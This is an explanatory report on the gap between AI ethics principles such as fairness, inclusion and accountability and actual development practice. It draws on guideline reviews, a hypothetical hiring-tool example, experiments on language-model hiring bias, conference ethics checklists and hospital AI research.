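# Whether ethical principles such as fairness and accountability are put into practice during AI development

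## The principles, and what counts as operationalising them

AI ethics principles are general statements of the values that artificial intelligence should respect, such as fairness, privacy and accountability. Governments, companies and professional bodies have written many sets of them. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 84 such documents. The first set agreed between governments was the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, which last revised it in May 2024. The Recommendation has no legal force, but countries that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it.

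Principles like these affect a system only when someone who builds it does something differently. Sanderson and colleagues, who interviewed scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency, describe a large gap between the principles and any technique that a developer can readily use. This is usually called the principle-practice gap. To operationalise a principle is to turn it into a requirement, measure, procedure or power to decide that can change what developers build or release. For example, a company operationalises fairness when it lets testers hold back a product that wrongly rejects more women than men, but not when it only publishes a commitment to fairness.

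### Four values and one hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The software scores each CV by comparing it with older CVs that recruiters have rated, then shows an employer the top twenty. The company could put forward men and women at equal rates and still fail on several different values by offering a form that blind applicants cannot fill in, consulting no job seekers, and leaving rejected applicants with nobody to complain to.

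Fairness means treating people and groups without unjustified disadvantage. A hiring tool is unfair if it ranks a woman below an equally qualified man because of her sex, or if it passes over women as a group for reasons unrelated to the job. Fairness can be measured in several ways, and Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* that the same algorithm can look biased by one measure and fair by another.

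Equity goes beyond identical treatment by taking account of people's unequal starting points and needs. For example, an applicant may have left work for four years to care for a parent. If a company's hiring tool scores the gap in her CV as it would anyone else's, she drops down the list. An equitable design might let her take a skills test in place of the employment history. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, distinguishes equal treatment from equal outcomes. On Suk's account, the aim of equity is to reduce unjust gaps in outcome, and different treatment is only a means to that end. If carers do just as badly after the company adds the skills test, it has treated them differently without achieving equity.

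Suk concedes that this aim is itself a value commitment, and other researchers use "equity" differently or leave it vague. Kim and colleagues found that only 27% of 202 papers on equity and technology define the term. Some definitions are based on need. In a well-known example, children are watching a baseball game over a fence, and the short child gets boxes to stand on while the child in a wheelchair gets a ramp. Other definitions are based on contribution, so people are rewarded for what they have put in. In hiring, that could favour the applicant with the unbroken record, which is close to the opposite result. A third group equates equity with equality. An applicant learns little from a promise of "equitable hiring" until the company picks one of these definitions.

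Inclusion means giving the people a system affects a part in shaping it, and making it work for them. *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines it as a process of "proactively involving and representing" both the people who feel the system's effects and those who influence it. For the hiring tool, that would mean giving job seekers a say before the company settles how the tool works. Collecting more CVs from women is useful because it makes the data more diverse, but it doesn't give women a say in the tool's design. Balanced results don't guarantee inclusion either. The US standards agency NIST warns in its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) that a system with somewhat balanced predictions across groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

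How much say people get also matters. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) draws on a survey of research and interviews to show that AI projects mostly consult people on particular parts of a system without letting them make decisions. For example, the hiring company might ask a panel of job seekers about the wording of its rejection emails but not about whether it should rank CVs at all.

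Recent work on AI borrows its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a court, a regulator, a parliament or a journalist. Consequences range from a fine to bad publicity, but they have to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. A company that publishes a description of its hiring tool is being transparent, which helps a forum, but this alone does not make it accountable to anyone. Consulting people beforehand is not accountability either, since on this definition an actor answers for its conduct afterwards.

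A company would be accountable to a rejected applicant if she could take her case to a regulator that could make the company explain the ranking and order it to change the tool. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) goes further and argues that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, should have a place in the forum that judges such cases.

In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. The mechanism is much easier to check. Kun (2025) applies the idea to AI itself in *Can AI be Accountable?* and concludes that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI, let alone sanction it. The OECD holds accountable the organisations and individuals who play an active role in an AI system's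 lifecycle, whom a regulator can summon.

### The development lifecycle

The development lifecycle runs from choosing a problem, through data, training and testing, to release and monitoring. The OECD lists seven phases and notes that developers often move back and forth between them. Each phase includes at least one decision that can determine whether developers put an ethical value into practice.

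In planning and design, the most far-reaching decision is probably the choice of target variable, the quantity the model learns to predict. This is often a stand-in for what its makers care about. A hiring company, for example, wants to know who would do the job well, but it has no record of that for people who weren't hired, so it uses recruiters' ratings. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) imagine an engineer whose model, trained on such ratings, rates women as less suitable. He collects many more records of women, but this changes nothing because the new ratings carry the same prejudice. His colleague has a smile detector that misses women's smiles, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her problem arose in the second phase, collecting and processing data, where developers decide whose data to gather.

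The third phase is building a model or adapting an existing one. Developers usually try many versions and keep the one that does best on a chosen measure, so the choice of measure is the key decision. If they measure overall accuracy, they may choose a version that makes most of its mistakes on a small group, because a small group has little effect on the average. The team then tests the model and decides which groups to report separately. A team that compares only men and women will not notice that the tool marks down older applicants. NIST considers it best practice to separate the people who verify a model from those who build it.

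At release, someone decides whether the tool is good enough to sell, and for what uses. During operation, someone decides whether to keep measuring. The people who apply through the tool may differ from those in the training data, and Suresh and Guttag point out that users can act on a model's output in ways its designers didn't plan for. For example, a recruiter might treat rank 21 as a rejection. The last phase is retirement, which can come at any time once the tool is in use, and the company has to decide what finding would make it withdraw the product. Since 2024, the OECD principles have called for mechanisms to override, repair or decommission systems that risk causing undue harm.

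### A five-step test

The test below was devised for this report and is not an established standard. It grades how far developers have gone from stating a value to building it into the system. The right-hand column applies the test to fairness between men and women in the hiring tool.

| Step | What has to be true | The hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mentioned | The people responsible for the system have stated the value | The company's website promises fair hiring |
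| 2. Turned into a requirement or measure | The system can pass or fail | The rates at which the tool selects men and women may differ only by a set amount |
| 3. Assigned to someone with authority | A particular person or body has to act on the result | The head of testing must approve each version |
| 4. Able to change or stop the system | A bad result leads to redesign, delay or withdrawal | A failed check blocks the sale until the team replaces the recruiters' ratings |
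| 5. Checked after release | Someone measures the system in real use and can still act | Employers send in their results every quarter, and the head of testing can switch the ranking off |

Under the definition given earlier, a value is operationalised only when it reaches step 4. A company can measure the gap between men and women every week (step 2) and still sell the tool. Step 3 is also insufficient if the head of testing has a formal right to refuse approval but is fired for using it. The best evidence for step 4 is therefore a case in which a system changed, though a binding rule is also some evidence.

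In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) describes a concern that never got that far. Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company, learned that a client seeking help with its software was involved in harm to migrant families at international borders. She and a co-worker drafted a letter of objection, with her immediate manager's support. As she recalled, a chief officer's answer was basically "do your job", and management hired an outside contractor to help the client. Francine had spotted the problem and spoken up, as most ethics tools train people to do, but she had no authority over the decision.

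The steps usually build on one another, but a system can skip some. For example, an outside auditor might check a released tool even though nobody inside the company had the power to block its release. Grades can also differ between values, so the hiring company might reach step 5 on fairness but only step 1 on inclusion. The test shows how seriously an organisation treats a value, but not whether it chose a sensible measure. If the company defined fairness as predicting recruiters' ratings equally well for men and women, it could pass all five steps and still reproduce the recruiters' prejudice.

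### What each kind of evidence can show

Documents are the easiest evidence to get, and they can settle step 1 and sometimes step 2. Chi, Lurie and Mulligan (2021), in *Reconfiguring Diversity and Inclusion for AI Ethics*, analysed 46 documents from Google, Microsoft and Salesforce. The documents largely omitted the word "equity" and in places used "fairness" instead. They are good evidence of how the three firms present ethics to engineers and customers, but weak evidence of what their teams built. Chi and colleagues say they read them to learn how companies interpret these ideas, not as a source of objective facts. They had also hoped to study Amazon, but gave up because they found too few documents on AI ethics. The shortage could mean that Amazon was doing less than the others, or only that it was publishing less.

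Wording can also change for reasons unrelated to engineering. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, and the agency is revising the text. The new version will mention equity less often, whether or not developers have changed their practices.

In a survey, the same questions are answered by many practitioners, meaning people whose job is to design, build, test or manage AI systems. With a good sample, a survey can show how common a belief or a reported habit is. But the answers are self-reports, so someone may tick "we consider fairness" because of one meeting. People who care about ethics are also probably more likely to reply.

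Interviews get closer to steps 3 and 4, because the interviewer can ask who decided and what happened next. A survey probably wouldn't have turned up Francine's letter. But interviews usually reach fewer people. Sanderson and colleagues held 21 interviews inside a single organisation, with volunteers and people earlier participants had suggested, and they acknowledge that these views may not represent AI developers in general. The interviewers began by drawing out the three or four principles, of eight, that mattered most in each person's work, and a scientist who maps crops might reasonably choose principles other than fairness. So although fairness came up in only 10 of the 21 interviews, participants in the other 11 were not necessarily neglecting it.

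Experiments can show cause because they vary one thing and hold the rest fixed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked fourteen language models whether to call applicants for real job postings. The applicants came in pairs that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured the White names by 2.12 percentage points. The models released since then either showed no significant gap or favoured the Black names, by up to 3.01 points. In the same test for sex, ten of the twelve newer models favoured women.

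Despite that result, newer models may still put women at a disadvantage. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a salary for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with the same work history, education and skills. All five gave the male versions a higher average salary, by roughly 1 to 3 percent. Part of that gap came from descriptive words that the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Even with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models that they retested in the role of an ordinary recruiter. So a model's apparent fairness can depend on whether the experimenter asks about interviews or pay. Neither experiment tested a finished product in use by an employer, where the seller has added its own instructions and a recruiter may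 overrule the ranking.

Audits of working systems can cover that, and they are the main evidence for step 5. The auditor compares the results of a tool in use across groups, which requires data and usually the cooperation of whoever holds them. The comparison leaves out anyone who never reached the tool, such as a blind applicant who could not complete the form. Suk also argues that measures of association can detect a disparity but not the mechanism behind it, even with unlimited data. An auditor who finds that the tool selects too few women cannot yet tell the company whether to replace the recruiters' ratings, gather different CVs or rewrite the job advert.

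## What ethics guidelines say about fairness, inclusion and accountability

Fairness and accountability each appear in most AI ethics guidelines. Several research teams have collected large sets of guidelines and recorded which principles each one contains. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) wrote the review of 84 documents that Sanderson and colleagues cite. According to *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), two researchers independently coded those documents by hand and grouped the resulting 63 labels, such as "non-bias" and "redress", into eleven principles.

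*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) covers a sample of 36 documents. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) compares 112 documents from governments, companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 documents.

| Review | Documents | Coding | Fairness | Accountability |
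|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 63 labels in 11 principles | 81% | 71%, as part of "responsibility" |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 47 principles in 8 themes | 100% | 97% |
| Schiff and colleagues | 112, from 25 countries | Two coders scored 25 topics as absent, minor or substantive | Among the top five topics | Outside the top five |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200, from 37 countries | Team members coded a share each, then one person checked everything | Among the five most common principles | Among the five most common principles |

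Much of the difference between 81% and 100% probably comes from how the reviewers chose documents. Fjeld and colleagues chose influential ones and left out those on data science and robotics. Corrêa and colleagues included such documents and object to choosing by popularity, because they argue that representing world opinion requires as many viewpoints as possible. Including an obscure robotics charter that never mentions fairness, for example, would lower the percentage.

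Reviewers also draw the categories differently. Jobin and colleagues include equality under "justice and fairness", while Schiff and colleagues treat inequality as a topic separate from "bias and fairness". A guideline's statement that AI should not widen the gap between rich and poor would therefore count towards fairness only in the first review. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) reports a far lower figure from a review by Attard-Frost and colleagues, who found fairness and accountability in only 20 of 47 guidelines. Attard-Frost and colleagues were studying the ethics of business practices, so they may have counted a narrower range of statements.

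All of these samples are weighted towards rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues found, and no African or South American country produced any. Corrêa and colleagues found one from Africa among more than twice as many documents. They point out that 17 of the 55 African Union states have data protection laws, so a search for "guidelines" may miss how those countries express the same concerns. The agreement on fairness seems to hold where there are enough documents to compare. In a review for the Council of Europe, privacy and "justice and fairness" were the principles that varied least between the Council's member countries and the rest of the world.

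Most of these guidelines name a value and go no further, which puts them at step 1 of the five-step test. Corrêa and colleagues found practical tools in about 2% of the documents they reviewed, and 98% offered guidance with no legal force. Schiff and colleagues considered recording whether each organisation proposed a way to monitor or evaluate its principles, but dropped such categories because the material was largely absent or too vague to code reliably. They call this "arguably a finding in itself".

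### Inclusion as a part of fairness

A high count of documents that mention fairness is weak evidence that they address inclusion. Jobin and colleagues grouped inclusion, equity, diversity and accessibility under "justice and fairness", so a document whose only relevant line is a promise to remove bias from data counts the same as one that demands a role for disabled people in design. Corrêa and colleagues gave diversity, inclusion, pluralism and accessibility a separate category, though they left equity with fairness. That category appeared in 41.6% of their British documents, making it the seventh most common principle in that group.

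Ethics guidelines often group fairness with diversity and inclusion. The European Commission expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) lists "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" as a single requirement. Chi and colleagues found that the Google, Microsoft and Salesforce documents often mentioned diversity and inclusion in support of fairness, not as principles of their own.

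Chi and colleagues accept that this makes ethical work easier for engineers to act on. An engineer can check whether a dataset contains enough recordings of older speakers, but can't single-handedly give older people a say in the company's decisions.

But the wider meaning of inclusion tends to be overlooked. Suppose a voice assistant misunderstands people who stammer. If the company treats this as a fairness problem, its engineers collect recordings of people who stammer and train the model until its error rate falls. If the company also asked those people what they wanted, they might say that the assistant should wait longer before cutting them off, or that they would rather type. Comparing error rates between groups of speakers would not reveal either preference.

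Chi and colleagues also describe a shift away from civil rights, which they compare with American companies in the 1980s replacing commitments to hire Black Americans with a commitment to "diversity". Companies could stretch that word to cover differences in lifestyle, dress or ways of thinking, which the law did not protect. Similarly, a company could call a set of face photographs diverse because it varies in lighting, location and hairstyle, without checking how well it represents the groups that discrimination law covers. The companies' diversity specialists might notice this problem, but Chi and colleagues found that the AI ethics work appeared disconnected from their work.

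How organisations wrote their guidelines is some evidence of how seriously they took inclusion. Schiff and colleagues scored each document on how many people and organisations took part in writing it. About half of the public-sector documents came from highly participatory processes, such as workshops or public comment periods. About three-quarters of the company documents came from a single organisation or a small closed group, even though many of those documents called for diverse and public participation. The scores rely on each document's account of how it was written, so some companies may have consulted more widely than they reported.

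### Who has to do what

Guidelines are often vague about who is accountable. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents rarely defined responsibility or accountability, and that they named different responsible parties, including developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry". Some even suggested holding AI accountable. Corrêa and colleagues cite a code from the software company Sage that extends responsibility to algorithms. This makes little sense under Bovens's definition, because fines and bad publicity do not affect an algorithm.

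The wording of guidelines can also hide who has to act. *Hidden Agents, Explicit Obligations* (2025) analysed 6,935 statements from 87 guidelines to identify who was supposed to do what. Developers, deployers and AI systems came up most often, but the guidelines overwhelmingly implied that developers and deployers had to act rather than saying so. A sentence such as "bias must be minimised" sets an obligation without naming anyone who has to meet it. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, only three were aimed specifically at developers or designers.

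Companies that sell AI to other companies can also leave it to their customers to decide whom diversity and inclusion should protect. Chi and colleagues describe Google, Microsoft and Salesforce as "ethics allocators", which claim expertise in AI ethics but leave this decision to customers. If the seller of a hiring tool provides a fairness dashboard and the employer never opens it, each can claim that the other was responsible for fairness.

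Under the OECD's accountability principle, "AI actors" should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles, according to their roles. For a hiring tool, that covers the seller, the employer and perhaps the firm that supplied the underlying model, but the OECD does not say how they should divide the duty. It also lists fairness among the values that AI actors should respect, but does not say how to measure it.

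NIST's framework is closer to a measure. NIST asks organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, and asks executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. But each organisation chooses its own metric and decides how large a gap between groups is acceptable, and the framework is voluntary. A company could record that its tool selects half as many women as men, have its chief executive accept the risk, and still be following these two instructions. The framework falls short of step 2 because it doesn't specify a result at which the tool fails.

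### Why principles may not be enough

The best-known criticism of relying on principles is the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Several scholars had noticed that AI principles resemble the classic principles of medical ethics, which are to do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and act justly. This seemed encouraging, since the medical principles have influenced how doctors behave. Mittelstadt argued that those principles work because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

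Medicine has a common aim that AI development lacks. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. The developer of a hiring tool works for a company that has to satisfy its owners and customers, and the applicants the tool rejects are not among them. Medicine's long history as a profession has also given doctors a fairly detailed idea of what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition.

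Medicine also has proven methods for working out what a principle requires in a particular case, such as hospital ethics committees and review boards, while AI teams have had few tested ways to turn a principle like fairness into a design decision. Medicine can enforce its principles because a doctor who betrays a patient can be sued or lose the licence to practise, whereas no board can stop a developer from writing software.

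Enforcement is probably the hardest of the four to replace. AI developers could build up traditions and methods over time, but these would help little if companies could ignore them without penalty. One possible substitute is customer pressure. Carroll and colleagues argue that companies would have a commercial reason to follow ethical principles if users preferred systems that respect them. They tested this by asking 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between imaginary AI systems with different ethical features. On average, people favoured privacy, fairness and transparency. But the largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. A company selling to people like these would gain few customers by making its product fairer, and Carroll and colleagues take the result as support for regulation.

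An early experiment supports Mittelstadt's doubts. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body for computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers how they would respond to 11 short scenarios that each required an ethical decision. Telling participants to consider the code did not observably change their answers compared with a control group.

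The experiment is good evidence that giving people a code and asking them to bear it in mind does little, but it doesn't show that codes are useless in a workplace. Participants answered questions about imaginary situations, so they couldn't cite the code in an argument with a manager or face consequences for breaking it. The code was also for computing in general, and a more specific instruction, such as "do not release a model until you have compared its errors for men and women", might have more effect.

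### Ethics washing and the reply to it

Some critics say that guidelines do harm. They usually call the problem ethics washing, which *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical* describes as using the language of principles in ambiguous and superficial ways to cover up wrongdoing. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, argues that talk of AI ethics replaces law with industry self-regulation and draws attention away from injustices that would be expensive for technology companies to fix. *Ethics as doing*, a chapter of the free online course Ethics of AI, adds that a company also looks like a safer investment if it seems able to anticipate criticism from journalists and regulators. Lee (2026), in *Metadata-Conditioned Moral Grammars*, notes scholars' concern that many frameworks remain abstract and hard to enforce.

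Schiff and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on what ethics guidelines cover, though it is mixed. Only about one in five company documents discussed in any detail how a particular law applied to AI, compared with more than half of public-sector documents. Company documents covered an average of 12 of 25 ethical topics, and public-sector documents covered 16.6. Companies also gave relatively high priority to bias and transparency, which engineers can appear to solve with technical fixes, while NGOs paid more attention to accountability.

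One would expect this if companies wanted to look ethical without inviting regulation. But company documents were also much shorter, averaging 14 pages against 39 for governments, and governments naturally have more to say about law. Companies discussed the topics they did cover in about as much depth as everyone else. To show ethics washing in a particular case, a critic would need to compare what the company promised with what it built.

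Defenders of ethical principles usually accept that the principles are weak on their own, but argue that they lead to something stronger. Schiff and colleagues found that public bodies were often deliberately laying the groundwork for future regulation. The European Union has since moved from guidelines to law with its AI Act (2024), which refers to the 2019 expert group's principles in its preamble. The Act makes fairness partly a legal duty by requiring providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It mentions including "diverse actors" only in the preamble, which is not binding, so inclusion remains mostly an aspiration.

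Another defence is that principles can influence the people who build AI even if they don't dictate a particular design. Seger (2022), in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*, concedes that high-level principles are a poor starting point for detailed rules, but argues that their main value is their effect on the culture of AI development. Employees can also appeal to principles. If Francine's company had published a commitment not to contribute to human rights abuses, she could have quoted it in her letter, and the chief officer would have had to explain why it didn't apply. But management could still have gone ahead. Principles seem most useful to employees when somebody with authority already has a reason to listen, such as a new law or a worried customer.

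### Equity and inclusion in US guidance since 2025

Governments can also remove values from their guidance. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the previous administration's main executive order on AI and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent researchers working with its AI Safety Institute new instructions that dropped "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" from the skills expected of them and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias".

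In July 2025, *America's AI Action Plan* instructed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change from its risk framework. The administration said it wanted to protect free speech and ensure that the AI it buys reflects truth and not "social engineering agendas". An executive order signed the same day, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, described diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI. Its main example was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders. The failure was real, and it shows that a crude attempt to make a model's output more diverse can make it less accurate.

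A researcher who works with the institute told *Wired* that ignoring fairness could let algorithms that discriminate by income or other characteristics go unchecked. Senator Edward Markey told the heads of large AI companies in a letter that the July order was unconstitutional because the government was using its contracts to influence what their chatbots say.

The 2023 text of the framework remains current until NIST publishes its revision. The clearest candidate for deletion is the recommendation that organisations prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risk. NIST will also have to reword its description of fairness, which includes "concerns for equality and equity". But the Action Plan does not require NIST to remove references to fairness or bias, so the recommendation to evaluate both could remain. Laws against employment discrimination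 apply to hiring tools regardless of the framework.

Unlike most ethics guidelines, the July order also sets consequences for violations. Federal contracts for large language models must require the model to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and a vendor that breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for shutting the system down. This makes the vendor accountable to federal agencies. It is much less clear how an agency would measure ideological neutrality.

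## The values stated in research papers and model documentation

Researchers often publish an AI method before anyone builds a product with it, and they have to argue in the paper that the method is worthwhile. Their reasons show what they value, or at least what they expect reviewers to value. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied these reasons in 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the most prestigious machine learning conferences.

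The team read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the most cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 line by line. Whenever a sentence presented some property as desirable, they recorded it as a value. A claim that a model trains in half the time, for example, would count towards efficiency. The team began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier research, added other values as they found them, and ended up with 59.

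| What the papers presented as desirable | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance, such as higher accuracy than earlier models | 96% |
| Generalisation, meaning good results on new data or tasks | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |
| Autonomy, justice or respect for persons | 0% |

Birhane and colleagues also graded how well each paper connected its work to a social need. Of the papers, 68% mentioned no such need, 17% named one without explaining the connection, and 15% gave at least some explanation. Only two papers mentioned that the work could do harm, and only one of those discussed it. The papers that didn't mention harm included some on face-swapping and on identifying people in images.

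Values that look purely technical can also affect fairness. The papers consistently measured performance as average accuracy, which can hide a model's failures on a small group. Researchers could give such a group more weight, but none of the papers discussed doing so.

Birhane and colleagues also argue that the dominant values concentrate power. For instance, authors who praised efficiency usually wanted to train larger models, which mostly helps organisations that can afford them. This argument is more debatable than the counts, because a method that halves the cost of training also helps a small university lab.

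Highly cited papers are good evidence of what the field rewarded, but not of what a typical researcher wrote. The sample may also miss work on fairness published at more specialised conferences, as Birhane and colleagues' own paper was. Coding the papers required judgement, and two people coding the same paper agreed only moderately on which values it contained, though they agreed well on whether it discussed harm.

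The 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues studied all date from before conferences began asking about social impact, so the study is now partly historical. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using word lists to detect ten values, one of which combined fairness, bias, privacy and ethics. Computer vision papers still emphasised performance, generalisation and novelty. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade, but Jiang and colleagues do not say whether fairness was one of them. Birhane and colleagues had also tried automatic coding, and found that it missed values expressed more subtly.

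### Impact statements and checklists

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible benefits and harms to society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected these statements from the 1,898 papers accepted that year, about 90% of which attempted one. By contrast, only 2 of the 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues studied had mentioned possible harm. The comparison is rough, because a statement could cover only benefits, but the rule got authors to write about a subject that most had previously left out.

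Many broader impact statements in NeurIPS papers were very short. The average was 169 words, and the shortest read "Not applicable". NeurIPS allowed very theoretical papers to opt out, and a quarter of theory papers did, compared with 2% of papers on applications. The statement in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, by contrast, was more than 4,300 words long. Privacy and fairness were common topics. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample closely for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and also found discussion of jobs and the environment, along with suggestions for reducing harm. Ashurst and colleagues found signs that authors wrote more about benefits than harms, but they used a crude measure, counting positive and negative words.

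NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist after a year. Its organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The current NeurIPS handbook (2026) still requires the checklist, which includes a question on whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts on society. The accompanying guidance, reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), gives unfair decisions about specific groups as an example of a negative impact.

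Authors may answer "no" if they explain why. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answers "no" and adds that it briefly mentions a benefit but does not address any harms, which describes the omission without explaining it. This example shows how little an author can write, though a single paper can't show how common such answers are.

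ICML still requires an impact statement, but its 2026 call for papers provides a ready-made one, which mentions many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors may copy it word for word if the impacts of their work are well established in the field. ICML encourages them to consider whether they should say more, but they can meet the requirement by pasting in the text, without having to think about fairness.

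The best recent evidence on how authors fill in checklists comes from EMNLP, a large conference on language technology. *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (ACL Rolling Review, 2025) announced that the conference would publish each accepted paper's checklist alongside it. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) then analysed the checklists of 3,214 papers. In the main programme, 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. When authors had to explain a "no" answer, 44.9% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing.

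Short answers can be adequate. "The data contains no personal information" may be all a reader needs, and a paper on grammar may have few risks to discuss. But some "yes" answers were unreliable. Jinnath and Zhao found authors who claimed to have discussed risks but cited a section that covered only technical limitations.

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that papers in that field often had no ethics statement, or had one that didn't engage with the ethical implications of the work. It argues that long checklists lead researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy, and that audio research conferences should instead require a separate page on ethics. Judging by NeurIPS in 2020, this would probably lead more authors to write a statement, though many would write only a few sentences.

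### Whether ethics review changes the research

Conferences can also press authors to change the research itself. At the largest ones, reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organisers can reject it. NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others only on conditions. This is a step 4 power in the five-step test, but organisers seem to use it rarely.

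Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, examined what authors do after reviewers flag their papers. They used ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, because it publishes all submissions and reviews, including those for rejected papers. Reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions between 2022 and 2026, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues found later public versions of 446 papers and checked whether the authors had changed the part the reviewer objected to.

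| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly a change of wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| A change to methods or procedures | 76 | 17% |

For some of the 76 papers, the authors had removed identifying information, obtained consent or added safety tests, but even they may have had other reasons for the change.

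Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and reviewers at the next conference might never learn of it. In Bovens's terms, reviewers are a forum that can question authors and impose consequences, but only until the conference decides on the paper. Nishi and colleagues therefore want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper.

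Timing is another obstacle. By the time reviewers see a paper, the researchers have usually collected the data and run most of the experiments, so adding a paragraph is much easier than changing the method.

The 17% figure probably understates the effect of ethics review. The sample leaves out flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes to satisfy reviewers, and projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag.

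### Hospital AI: writing about ethics and building systems

Ethical values seem at first to be far more prominent in the literature on AI in hospitals. *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 673 publications against six principles that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2021. Of these publications, 49% discussed inclusiveness and equity in depth, the highest share for any principle, and 29% discussed responsibility and accountability in depth.

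Most of the contrast with Birhane and colleagues' results comes from how the two teams chose their papers. Ihaddouchen and colleagues searched for terms related to ethics and kept only publications that discussed at least one WHO principle. A paper about a sepsis prediction model that never mentioned ethics would not be among the 673. Only a quarter of the publications were original research, and most of the rest were reviews and opinion pieces. A philosopher's article about bias in hospital AI will discuss equity in depth without making any hospital's model fairer.

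Only 44 of the publications developed a specific system, and their emphasis was different:

| WHO principle, discussed in depth | All 673 publications | The 44 that developed a system |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusiveness and equity | 49% | 36% |
| Transparency and explainability | 45% | 48% |
| Autonomy | 42% | 27% |
| Responsibility and accountability | 29% | 7% |
| Well-being and safety | 26% | 11% |
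| Responsiveness and sustainability | 6% | 0% |

The number of papers addressing accountability fell to three. The number addressing transparency did not fall much, probably because developers can build transparency into a model themselves. For example, one team that predicted deaths in intensive care added a display of how the importance of each measurement changed over time. But developers can't decide on their own who will answer to a patient's family after a wrong prediction, since that also depends on the hospital and the law.

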